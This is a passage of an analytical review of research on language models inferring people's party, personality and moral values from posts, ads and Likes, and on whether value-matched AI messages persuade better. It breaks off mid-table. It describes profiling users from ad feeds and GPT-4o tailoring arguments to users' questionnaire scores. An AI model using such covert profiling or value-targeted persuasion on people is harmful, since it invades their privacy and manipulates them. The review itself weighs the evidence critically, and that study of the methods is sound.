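A simple majority vote gives Democrat, by three to two. Alternatively, each guess can count in proportion to its confidence. If $y_i$ is 1 for Republican and 0 for Democrat, and $c_i$ is the confidence, the pooled score is

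$$s = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,y_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Here it is 7/11, or 0.64, which is above one half, so the answer is Republican. A third method takes a majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence. Here, only the text about church remains, so the answer is again Republican. This method usually worked best and produced the pooled figures for GPT-4o below.

| | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
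| Non-political text, one text at a time | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Non-political text, pooled | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Non-political text, pooled, after stricter filtering | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Political text, pooled | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Confidence mattered because most texts contained little information about party. GPT-4o's guesses were close to random when its confidence was lowest, but reached an F1 above 0.8 when it was highest. Majority voting over a person's texts raised F1 only from 0.578 to 0.613 on the filtered Reddit texts. If a model were right about 60% of single texts and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 21 texts would be right about 83% of the time. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that mistakes about a person tend to recur. For example, a model may repeatedly mistake a Democrat who hunts and drives a pickup for a Republican.

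The unfiltered Reddit figure of 0.799 is probably too high. GPT-4o had sorted the forums by subject using their descriptions, and those counted as non-political included r/FOXNEWS, r/climateskeptics and r/MarchAgainstNazis. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to remove texts that resembled political discussion. Its F1 on Reddit was only 0.67, so some political discussion probably remained after filtering.

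The models also did worst on the subjects closest to cultural taste. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 on discussions of religion, almost as high as on politics, and 0.698 on science. It scored lower on music, films, sport and fashion. The models generally did better on subjects whose vocabulary resembled that of political debate, or when many of the same people also discussed politics. Entertainment was more informative on Reddit than on Debate.org. The Reddit comments were more recent, and Lee and colleagues suggest that lifestyle has become more political. "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla" were among the words associated with confident guesses.

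GPT-4o improved on older methods more in convenience than in accuracy. Lee and colleagues trained conventional classifiers on people with known parties, and on single non-political texts the best of these scored 0.612 on Debate.org and 0.579 on Reddit. GPT-4o had a larger lead after guesses were pooled, but only the language models' guesses were weighted by confidence, although the probabilities from logistic regression could have been used in the same way. When both kinds of model used a simple majority vote, GPT-4o was ahead by only a few points.

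The people in the study were also easier to classify than most, because they had either stated a party affiliation or won approval in a partisan forum, and none were independents. Debate.org's archive had been public for years, so some of the arguments may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

Party is also different from moral values. If politics and a binding foundation correlate at 0.4, knowing people's politics would place about 63% of them in the correct half on that foundation. Guessing their party with 69% accuracy would place about 55% correctly, and guessing it with 80% accuracy would place about 58% correctly. Those figures are similar to the results from Likes for musicians. A language model might do better by detecting piety or respect for elders directly, but Lee and colleagues did not measure either.

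### Profiles from advertisements

The content a platform shows people can also reveal information about them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could profile Facebook users from the advertisements in their feeds. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped advertisers from selecting users by sensitive categories such as political belief or religious practice. But its delivery system still shows advertisements to the people most likely to respond, so different groups still see different ones.

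The data came from 891 Australian volunteers who filled in a questionnaire and installed a browser plugin that recorded 435,314 advertisements between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advertisement in words. It then guessed the user's characteristics from each browsing session and wrote a short note explaining the guesses. Finally, it combined all the notes about a user into an overall profile.

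The model identified gender correctly for 76% of users. Age was divided into seven brackets, and the model's guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. It chose the right party for 41.6% of users from five options: Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, "none" and "other".

A rule that always answered "Labor" would have been right for 37% of these volunteers. With two years of advertisements, accuracy was 41.6%, between four and five percentage points higher. The improvement looks larger against weaker baselines. Random guessing between the five options would be right 20% of the time, and the rule Chen and colleagues used for comparison, which always named the Coalition, was right for only 3% of users because the Coalition had few supporters in this sample.

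Chen and colleagues compared several models on 100 single sessions and found that newer models were no better at inferring a user's party from the advertisements. GPT-5 was right 25% of the time, the same as the average for six human judges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 31% of the time and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash 32%. With so few sessions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On gender, however, GPT-5 scored 76% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 60%. Better models can apparently infer more from the same advertisements when the information is there, but a handful of advertisements may reveal very little about how someone votes.

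The model was also about 223 times cheaper than the human judges and 52 times faster. A dishonest developer could therefore use a browser extension to profile many people at little cost, even if the profiles were often wrong.

### Personality from posts and chats

The results for personality vary more. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four small open models on three collections of writing by people with known personality test scores: student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments. The models classified each Big Five trait as present or absent. F1 reached 0.5 both for people with the trait and for people without it in only 13 of the 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and collection. Longer prompts with detailed descriptions of the trait made the models answer "present" more often, whether or not that was correct.

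The study's design made success unlikely, because half the Reddit texts had 25 words or fewer and the simple prompt instructed the open models to judge the text's content rather than the person. The study is good evidence that a basic prompt and a short text are not enough, but weaker evidence about what a capable model could do with a long history.

Di Cursi and colleagues also summarise a more successful 2024 study by Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz, in which 600 Americans completed a personality questionnaire and chatted with a bot based on GPT-4. When the bot was told to assess the user's personality, its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at about 0.44 on average, slightly better than the 2013 model's best result from Likes, 0.43 for openness. The estimates were least accurate when the bot acted as a neutral assistant, the role closest to ordinary use.

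Another study in the same summary used 15-minute interviews with 102 people and had much worse results. Most correlations were around zero or negative, and the best was 0.25, for agreeableness. The interview study's questionnaire had only ten items, which may explain part of the difference. In a third study, which used essays and other texts, the best correlations were between 0.25 and 0.29, and asking GPT-4 for its confidence made the predictions worse. Weighting by confidence, which worked well for predicting party, may therefore not work for traits or values.

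None of these studies gave the model a person's tastes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, came closer by asking whether models can recognise the trait behind a preference. They built a set of 1,200 preferences in areas such as travel and films, each meant to express a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits. A person high on neuroticism, for example, might prefer a three-hour stopover to a 45-minute one because it leaves time for delays.

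Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model, correctly named the trait behind a preference 54.5% of the time. It did very well when the preference expressed a high level of a trait, but was right for at most 40% of the preferences that expressed a low level. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them less likely to describe someone as, say, disorganised or closed to new ideas. Several of the studies that Di Cursi and colleagues reviewed found a similar bias towards flattering answers. If this bias extends to moral foundations, a model might seldom conclude that a user cares little about other people's suffering.

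Larger models could use the preferences almost perfectly. Given five preferences that expressed the same trait, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the matching answer from four options 99% of the time on a question about another subject. However, a language model had written the preferences to fit the traits, so the result shows that language models agree about which tastes go with which trait, but real people's tastes may not follow the same pattern. Real people are also less consistent. When the five preferences expressed a mixture of traits, Gemma's accuracy was 29%, barely better than the 25% from guessing.

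### Which values a post expresses

To infer values from someone's posts, a model first has to recognise the values in each post, and even people disagree about those. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans each rate 30 posts from real X feeds. They rated each post for how strongly it expressed each of the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's list. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

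For each post, the researchers calculated how similarly two people had ranked the 19 values, and the correlation averaged 0.20. Between a person and GPT-4o, it averaged 0.17, so GPT-4o agreed with a typical reader slightly less than another reader did. Both correlations understate agreement somewhat, because most values were absent from most posts and got a zero. If two people each see a single, different value in a post, their ratings correlate at about −0.05 even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The comparison between the two correlations is therefore more informative than their size.

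Some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. A model given only the text can't account for these differences between readers.

Epstein and colleagues improved the model in two steps. They first trained it further on 600 posts that readers had mostly agreed on, which raised its correlation with individual readers to 0.29. They then adjusted its predictions using each reader's answers to 25 extra questions, which raised the correlation to 0.33. The predictions now agreed with readers more than readers agreed with each other. But each person has to answer the 25 questions first, nearly as many as the 30 scored items in the whole MFQ.

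The study measured the values that readers saw in a post, not those of its author or of the people who liked it. Inferring a user's values from a liked post also requires guessing why the user liked it. One person may have liked the post about disabilities out of concern for equality, and another because a friend wrote it.

### Moral values outside the West

A model with few details about an individual may rely on information about their country from its training. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, tested how accurate that information is. Her co-authors include Jesse Graham, who helped create the original MFQ, and Mohammad Atari, who helped create the MFQ-2.

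*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that used survey answers on six moral foundations from 90,802 people in 48 countries, adjusted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. The researchers asked several versions of GPT, up to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the same questions, and repeated every question ten times. They ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google.

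The models overestimated how much people care about morality overall in some Western countries, such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also underestimated concern for purity and equality in most countries. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and questioned the models in the local languages, to check whether language caused the errors. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West.

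The human data came from online surveys, whose respondents may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. But *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models' moral ratings with answers from two established international surveys and found a similar regional gap. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others.

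A model can misjudge a country's average and still predict how individuals there differ. If it underestimated purity by the same amount for every Moroccan, it could still rank Moroccans correctly, and its correlation with their scores would be unaffected. The error matters when a system compares people across countries or uses a fixed cut-off. For example, a charity that sent its sacred-river appeal only to people with a predicted purity score above 15 would miss many Moroccans who would have welcomed it.

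### Group stereotypes in place of individuals

The more serious problem is that a model can present a group's average as a description of one person. Suppose a user mentions that he plays drums in a metal band. The model predicts a low purity score for him because it associates metal fans with low scores, but he fasts during Lent and takes his grandmother to Mass.

Such a model can still score well in a test. Imagine one that ignores every individual detail but knows the exact average of each person's group. Its predictions would correlate with people's real scores at

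$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between the groups' averages and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation among people in the same group. If differences between groups make up 16% of the total, the correlation is 0.4. That would beat every published prediction of moral foundations from Likes for musicians, although the model could not distinguish between any two members of the same group.

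Starting from the group average is sensible when there is little else to go on. The fault is in staying there as evidence about the person builds up. A good estimate combines the two:

$$\hat{v} = \mu + w\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average, $x$ is the score suggested by the person's own words and habits, and $w$ is how much weight this evidence should get, from 0 to 1. If metal fans average 10 on purity and the drummer's remarks about Lent suggest 20, a weight of 0.1 gives an estimate of 11 and a weight of 0.7 gives 17. A weight near zero is about right after one mention of a band, but after a year of conversations it would discard most of what the drummer had told the model. The studies of national averages suggest that $\mu$ is often wrong for people outside the West.

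In the interview study that Di Cursi and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 and a smaller version of it produced personality estimates that correlated with each other at 0.5 or more, but hardly at all with the participants' own scores. The two models may have been applying the same stereotypes, though they could also have shared some other bias. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that either is right. High confidence is not a safeguard either, since a strong stereotype may make a model confident about people who don't fit it.

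### The missing test

The most direct test would be to give a language model a list of the musicians, films and other pages a person likes, ask it to predict the person's MFQ scores, and compare the predictions with the person's own answers. There seems to be no published test of this kind. One of the closest studies is *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), in which a language model answered the MFQ-2 while playing invented people with various cultural characteristics. The researchers also had a model score each characteristic directly for its links with the six foundations, which gave them a second moral profile for every persona. Neither profile came from a real person, so comparing them can't show whether the model would predict a real person's values correctly.

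The Italian app LikeYouth has already collected the data needed for a proper test, Likes and MFQ answers from the same people, though researchers would need to check that the original consent covers giving the records to a language model. They should run the model once with each person's age, gender, religion and politics, and again with their Likes added. They should also calculate the correlation between predicted and actual MFQ scores separately for churchgoers, non-churchgoers and each party's voters. A model that relied only on group stereotypes would do well in the whole sample but fail within these groups.

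## Whether messages matched to moral values persuade better

Knowing voters' moral values, even from their own MFQ answers, helps a campaign persuade them only if messages work better when they fit those values. Researchers have tested this for more than a decade, first with messages they wrote themselves and more recently with messages and conversations from language models. Matched messages usually do better than messages that clash with the reader's values, but the evidence that they beat a good general message is much weaker.

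### Moral reframing

Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, ran some of the best-known experiments. In one of them, conservatives read an argument for same-sex marriage. One version made the usual liberal case, based on fairness and equality. The other appealed to loyalty by presenting same-sex couples as good Americans. In shortened form, the fairness version might read:

> Same-sex couples deserve the same rights as every other couple. A law that stops them marrying treats them as second-class citizens.

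And the loyalty version:

> Same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans. They serve in our armed forces, and their marriages make our country stronger.

*Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitude* (Kodapanakkal et al.) quotes the phrase "proud and patriotic Americans" from the original message. The rest is an illustration. Both versions are appeals for the same law.

Stanford News (2015) reports that the fairness version persuaded conservatives significantly less. Feinberg and Willer found that reframing also made conservatives more supportive of national health insurance, and liberals more supportive of high military spending and of making English the country's official language. The argument for military spending, for example, presented the armed forces as a route to social equality.

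These experiments matched arguments to readers' political side, not to their individual MFQ scores. The arguments also differed in more than the moral value they appealed to. The loyalty version may have worked partly because it was new to conservatives, or because it described gay people as members of the reader's own group.

Later results have been mixed. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, list more successes than failures. In a 2013 experiment, also by Feinberg and Willer, a message about cleansing a contaminated environment made conservatives' attitudes as pro-environmental as liberals'. Kaplan and colleagues found that reframed videos weakened American conservatives' opposition to masks for at least a week. Kalla and colleagues ran a field experiment in which conversations tailored to the values each person had expressed increased support for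 abortion rights. But Day and colleagues found that reframing worked only with conservative values, and several other teams found no benefit.

Feinberg and Willer (2019) blame some of the failures on how researchers wrote the messages. In their view, as Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla summarise it, a reframed message has to arouse the right moral emotion and sound right to its audience. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can blame almost any failure on the wording.

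Reframing can also provoke resistance. *Putting morality to work*, a University of Delaware dissertation, tested reframed messages about COVID-19 boosters and safe-sex education on conservative Christians. In some cases the messages seemed to make readers angrier and more inclined to argue back. People who oppose a policy on moral grounds may resent an outsider using their own values to promote it.

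People seldom reframe arguments without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer asked participants to write a message that would win over political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla gave 249 American liberals a choice between two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience, and 73% chose the one based on conservative values. Those who chose it mostly did so because they expected it to work, while those who rejected it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs. A language model could write such messages for campaigners, which might also ease some of their discomfort about appealing to values they don't share.

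### What 702 experiments found on average

Moral reframing is a type of motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments on motivational matching, with 206,482 participants in total. The average effect was $r = 0.20$ (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22).

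Here $r$ measures how strongly receiving the matched message, as opposed to another message, goes with being persuaded. If responses follow a bell curve and the two groups are the same size, the chance that a random reader of the matched message responds more favourably than a random reader of the other message is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. At $r = 0.20$ the chance is 61%, compared with 50% if matching made no difference.

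The size of the effect depended on what the researchers compared the matched message with.

| Comparison message | Average $r$ | Chance that the matched message does better |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the reader's motives | 0.30 | 67% |
| Has nothing to do with the reader's motives | 0.19 | 61% |
| Generic, the same for everyone | 0.17 | 60% |
| Fits the reader's motives weakly | 0.16 | 59% |

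An experiment that compares a matched message only with a conflicting one combines two effects. If $\tau$ is how far a message moves readers, then

$$\tau_{\text{matched}} - \tau_{\text{conflicting}} = (\tau_{\text{matched}} - \tau_{\text{generic}}) + (\tau_{\text{generic}} - \tau_{\text{conflicting}})$$

The first bracket is what a campaign gains by matching. The second is the harm that a conflicting message does, which a campaign can avoid by sending everyone the generic message. The average $r$ of 0.30 between matched and conflicting messages is a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, and the average $r$ of 0.17 between matched and generic messages is a difference of about 0.35. On these averages, a little under half of the gap between matched and conflicting messages would come from the second bracket. The split is rough because the two averages come from different experiments.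 Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also point out that if the main benefit lies in avoiding conflict, one generic message might achieve much of it without profiling anyone.

A gain of 0.35 standard deviations over a generic message would still be valuable, but moral matching may well achieve less in a real campaign. The average covers motives of every kind, such as wanting to fit in or to avoid losses, so it is not an estimate for moral foundations. In many experiments, researchers put people in a certain frame of mind and then matched the message to it. Effects averaged 0.22 in those experiments, compared with 0.17 when researchers measured a characteristic people already had. 64% of the studies used student samples. Effects were larger for consumer products than for health, and larger soon after the message than later. The review also covers only studies published by the end of 2018, before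 language models could write convincing appeals.

The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one campaign. For most outcomes, the expected range for a new study's result ran from $r = -0.20$ or lower to above 0.50. A matched message could therefore work much better than the message it replaced, about as well, or worse.

### Climate messages and measured values

*Green and Good? (2024)* describes an experiment that matched messages to people's own MFQ scores. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They gave 715 American adults a shortened MFQ, then randomly assigned each person one of six short texts about climate change. All six opened with the same general statement that humans are changing the climate. The control text ended there, and each of the others added an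 argument for action based on one of the five foundations.

Matching did not increase support for climate policies. For instance, people who cared strongly about purity were no more likely to favour tougher fuel standards after the purity message than their scores would otherwise predict.

The participants also rated how convincing, meaningful and memorable their text was, on a scale from 1 to 7. On these ratings, the effects of the care and loyalty messages did depend on people's values. For each extra point on the six-point care scale, ratings of the care message rose by 0.41 points relative to the control text. That is a difference of about 0.7 points between someone one standard deviation below average on care and someone one standard deviation above. The gap came mainly from people who did not strongly value care or loyalty, who rated the corresponding message significantly below the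 control text. People who did value them rated it somewhat above the control text, but not significantly. The researchers therefore found evidence for the second of the two brackets above and none for the first.

Finding no significant benefit is weak evidence that there was none. With around 120 people per text, an experiment can reliably detect only average differences between two texts of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, and detecting a difference that depends on people's values usually takes a larger sample. The experiment could easily have missed a gain as large as the one the meta-analysis found for matched messages over generic ones. Most participants also already supported climate policies, which left less room for support to rise, and 63% were liberals.

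The same experiment tested whether moral messages increase hostility between opposing sides. The researchers expected people to become angrier at opponents after reading a message that matched their own values, but this mostly did not happen. However, the fairness message made extremely liberal participants more willing to have people with opposing environmental views as friends or colleagues, and conservatives less willing. A campaign that measured only support for its policy would miss both effects.

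### Appeals written by ChatGPT

A language model can write a version of an appeal for each moral foundation in seconds. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues as evidence that messages ChatGPT fits to people's psychology outperform messages that are not personalised. The experiments' results for moral values were more mixed than this summary suggests.

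In one of the experiments, ChatGPT wrote five short speeches for climate action from minimal instructions. For the fairness speech, for example, the team asked for an ad "tailored to people scoring high on the moral foundation of fairness". Then 192 people divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found each one, and completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ).

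People who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness gave the fairness speech about 0.25 standard deviations more points. The equivalent figures were 0.22 for authority and 0.17 for loyalty. People's care and purity scores were not significantly linked to the points they gave the matching speeches. Noise in the questionnaire can't easily explain the null results for care and purity, since the fairness scale was the least consistent of the five in this sample (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.60, against 0.73 for care and 0.77 for purity) yet showed the strongest matching effect.

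The river-cleanup charity hoped to appeal to care and purity. On this evidence, even with donors' exact MFQ scores, it could not have predicted which donors would prefer the appeal about sick children and which the one about a sacred river. Different speeches might produce a different result, because the experiment tested only one for each value.

### What a preference for a message shows

When people divide 100 points among five speeches, the points show which speech they like best, but not how much any speech changes their minds. Even someone whom none of the speeches could persuade would have 100 points to give out. Suppose a woman's support for climate action is 40 out of 100, and any of the five speeches would raise it to 43. She may still give 60 points to the fairness speech because she likes it most. Matching would then look powerful, although a campaign would gain nothing by choosing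 her favourite.

The method has the advantage of removing differences in people's initial support for climate action. But it does not include a general speech, so even a strong preference for the matching speech would not show that matching works better than giving everyone the single best speech.

Asking people to rate one message at a time removes the forced choice, but their ratings may still reflect agreement with the speaker's values. For example, a patriotic person can find a patriotic speech for a carbon tax compelling without changing their opinion of the tax.

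In another experiment by Matz's team, 320 people each read only one climate speech, based on either fairness or loyalty. The researchers counted a speech as a match based on the reader's political ideology, not their MFQ scores. People rated a speech as more effective when it fitted their politics, with a standardised effect of 0.23. The effect on how much they said they would donate to the politician giving the speech was 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.30, so the experiment could not rule out an effect on donations as large as the one on ratings.

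In an earlier experiment, 196 people read all five speeches and said how much they would hypothetically donate to each politician, up to $100. For each standard deviation more liberal a person was, they offered about $2 more to politicians who appealed to care and fairness than to those who appealed to loyalty, authority and purity.

### Conversations fitted to moral values

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tested whether GPT-4o could use people's moral values to persuade them in conversation. In November 2024 they gave American adults the MFQ, then randomly divided 2,877 of them into two groups. One group discussed transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges, while the other went straight to the final questions.

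The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's MFQ results and told it to listen, look for common ground and argue for transgender rights from the values that mattered most to that person. In their examples, it cited the guidelines of leading medical associations to someone who valued authority, and spoke of human dignity and the sanctity of life to someone who valued purity.

People who had chatted with GPT-4o were more supportive immediately afterwards, by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the measure and the statistical adjustments. The table gives the most heavily adjusted estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

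| | Immediately afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Support for rights (standard deviations) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Intention to act, such as signing a petition (standard deviations) | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |
| Warmth towards transgender people (points out of 100) | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Combined index (standard deviations) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.30) | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.23) |

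A week later, none of these estimates could be distinguished from zero. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded. The effect on intentions clearly did, but the estimate for support barely changed. It lost statistical significance because fewer than half of the participants returned, which made it less precise.

Uneven dropout also weakens the immediate results. About 12% of the people assigned to the conversation left before the end, compared with 1.5% of the others. If those who left were mostly people who disliked the topic or the chatbot, the remaining group would have looked more supportive even without any persuasion. The researchers adjusted for known differences, such as how warmly people had felt towards transgender people beforehand. When they also assumed the worst possible pattern of dropout, only the effect on intentions stayed above zero.

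The experiment can't show whether moral matching helped, because every conversation was matched. An equally polite GPT-4o with no access to MFQ scores might have done just as well.

GPT-4o also did not match its arguments very closely to each person's values. The researchers used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the moral content of the chats, and fairness was the dominant value in roughly nine out of ten. GPT-4o used both of a person's two most important values in 36% of the chats, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%. It did adapt slightly. Going from the lowest possible loyalty score to the highest raised loyalty's share of the moral content by about six percentage points, and the same change for fairness raised its share by about 26 points. Crabtree and colleagues suggest that transgender rights may lend themselves to arguments from fairness, or that GPT-4o's safety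 training favours such arguments. The human participants in Feinberg and Willer's writing task had also mostly failed to use their opponents' values.

Among people who had chatted with GPT-4o, those whose conversations fitted their values more closely warmed more towards transgender people. A chat that used both of a person's top values was associated with a gain about 4.8 points larger than one that used neither. The researchers controlled for people's politics, fairness and care scores, initial warmth and engagement in the chat, but they did not randomly assign how closely the chats matched people's values. People who were already open to persuasion may have said more about what they valued, which would have helped GPT-4o find a fitting argument. A week later, closer matching no longer predicted a larger gain.

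### Personalised messages against general ones

A fairer test gives some people a personalised AI message and others a general one, then compares how far each group's opinions move. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two such experiments from May 2024, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in one of four ways:

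- a single general message;
- a single message tailored to the person's background, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly;
- a six-turn interview in which its questions encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds.

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The persuasive treatments generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The interview tended to persuade least, and the tailored message did about as well as the general one.

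The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 percentage points, a threshold that is small in absolute terms but large compared with the effect of the messages themselves. If a general message moved people by three points and a tailored one moved them by 3.75, the tailored message would be a quarter more effective, but the experiments would probably not have detected the difference.

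The tie also provides little evidence about whether a different argument would have worked better, because the tailored and general messages made largely the same arguments. The researchers found this by having GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text. They wanted the arguments to match so that they could vary the presentation while holding the content constant. Moral reframing changes the argument itself, for example from equal rights to patriotism.

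The two studies by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues described earlier also found little or no benefit from personalisation. Moral reframing performed poorly in the 2025 study, which is the most direct evidence against the technique in AI conversations. However, that study tested a general instruction to reframe, and an instruction based on each person's MFQ answers might work better.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reports the best-known result in favour of personalisation. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, which in some debates received basic demographic facts about its opponent. According to Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-4 with these facts out-argued a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. However, that result reflects both GPT-4's skill at arguing and its knowledge of the other person. Without the facts, GPT-4 had a smaller lead over humans, which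 could have been due to chance. This suggests that the facts helped, but it doesn't establish how much, because one lead can easily be clear and the other uncertain even when they are about the same size.

Matz's team also compared general messages with ones matched to people's personality traits. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike shoes, fitting each to one person's most distinctive trait. The 297 participants had taken a personality test months earlier. People whose first Rome advertisement was personalised were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people whose first was general. For the shoes, the difference was about $5 and not significant.

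Meguellati and colleagues tested one-line phone advertisements on 400 people. An advertisement written by GPT-3.5 for people high in openness scored 4.14 out of 5 with that group and 3.71 with others. Advertisements written for people high in neuroticism did no better with that group than with others, and if anything slightly worse. The researchers attribute the openness result to matching, but they compared different people reading the same advertisement and didn't test a version written for a general audience. People high in openness may like new phones more. In the Matz experiments, extraverts were willing to pay more for an iPhone whichever advertisement they saw.

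In a second experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, 800 people chose between complete, unpersonalised phone advertisements made by AI and by humans. They preferred the AI version 59% of the time. Their preference for AI was strongest for advertisements based on expert endorsement or popularity, and negligible for those based on scarcity. An advertiser may gain a good deal from using AI to improve one advertisement for everybody, without knowing anything about its viewers.

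### Why the answers differ

The main experiments differ in three ways that affect whether matching appears to work.

| Experiment | Fitted to | Compared with | Outcome | Did matching help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | Political side | Argument from the other side's values | Persuasion | Yes |
| Climate texts, 2024 | MFQ scores | Short statement without a moral argument | Policy support and ratings | No, but mismatches lowered some ratings |
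| ChatGPT's climate speeches | MFQ scores | Speeches based on other foundations | Points for each speech | For three foundations out of five |
| ChatGPT's Rome advertisement | Personality trait | Simple general advertisement | Ratings and stated spending | Yes |
| Transgender rights conversations | MFQ scores | No conversation | Support, warmth and intentions | Unknown |
| GPT-4 on immigration and schools | Demographics and politics | Strong general message | Change in opinion | No clear gain |

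How well matching appears to work probably depends most on the comparison message. Matching looks best against a message that clashes with the reader's values, and worst against a strong general one. General messages also vary in quality. ChatGPT wrote the general Rome advertisement from a one-sentence request, while GPT-4 wrote the general messages on immigration and schools after being told to act as an expert in persuasion and guided through several steps. Personalisation may have helped the Rome advertisement partly because it gave ChatGPT something specific to write about. With a better request, the general version might have been equally persuasive.

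Some outcomes are also easier to change than others. People can like a message without changing their opinions or spending, so ratings often respond when those don't. Opinions on immigration or abortion may also be more firmly held than a preference between two holiday advertisements. An appealing picture of quiet gardens or busy cafés can sway someone with no strong feelings about Rome, but someone reading a message about immigration has often heard years of arguments about it already.

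The third difference is the attribute used to match messages to people. Studies that used MFQ scores had inconsistent results, even though moral values ought to be a better guide than demographic facts. People's loyalty scores predicted which of ChatGPT's speeches they preferred, but in the other climate experiment, people who valued loyalty did not rate the loyalty message significantly higher than a plain statement.

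Chance accounts for some of the disagreement too, because most of the experiments are small for the effects they are looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people in each. The whole conversation about transgender rights moved the combined index by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. If a quarter of that came from moral matching, $\delta$ would be 0.05, and a comparison between matched and unmatched conversations would need about 6,300 people in each group. The original experiment had fewer than 1,500 in each.

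## What happens when the values are guessed rather than measured

Most experiments on moral matching begin with a questionnaire. A campaign that writes to strangers has no such answers and must rely on a model's guesses, so some readers will get an appeal to values they don't hold. The effects found with MFQ scores are therefore close to the most a guessing system could achieve with the same messages. How much of the benefit remains depends on how often the guesses are right and how much damage the wrong ones do.

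### The expected gain

Suppose a message that fits a reader's values does better than a good general message by an amount $b$, and one that doesn't fit does worse than the general message by $c$. If the guess is right with probability $p$, the average gain per reader is

$$G = p\,b - (1-p)\,c$$

When the loss from a mismatch equals the gain from a match, this simplifies to $(2p-1)\,b$. Guesses from Likes for musicians put about 61% of people in the correct half on the binding foundations, which leaves 22% of the full benefit. For fairness the figure is 54%, which leaves 8%.

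The gain disappears when $p$ falls to

$$p^{*} = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a mismatch loses twice as much as a match gains, the campaign needs to guess correctly 67% of the time to break even. None of the direct tests reached that accuracy across a whole sample. In the invented example of the care and purity appeals, the purity appeal gained one point with the right readers and lost three with the wrong ones, so the campaign needed to be right 75% of the time.

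A campaign can also send the binding appeal only to the tenth of readers with the highest predicted scores, the individualising appeal only to the tenth with the lowest, and the general message to everyone else. The model would then be correct for 73% of the targeted readers, or 59% if its predictions were as weak as those for fairness.

The next table applies these figures to an audience of one million. It assumes that a matched message persuades one more reader per hundred than the general message, so knowing everyone's values perfectly would win over 10,000 more people.

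| Readers who get a tailored message | Guesses that are right | Mismatch costs half of $b$ | Mismatch costs $b$ | Mismatch costs twice $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
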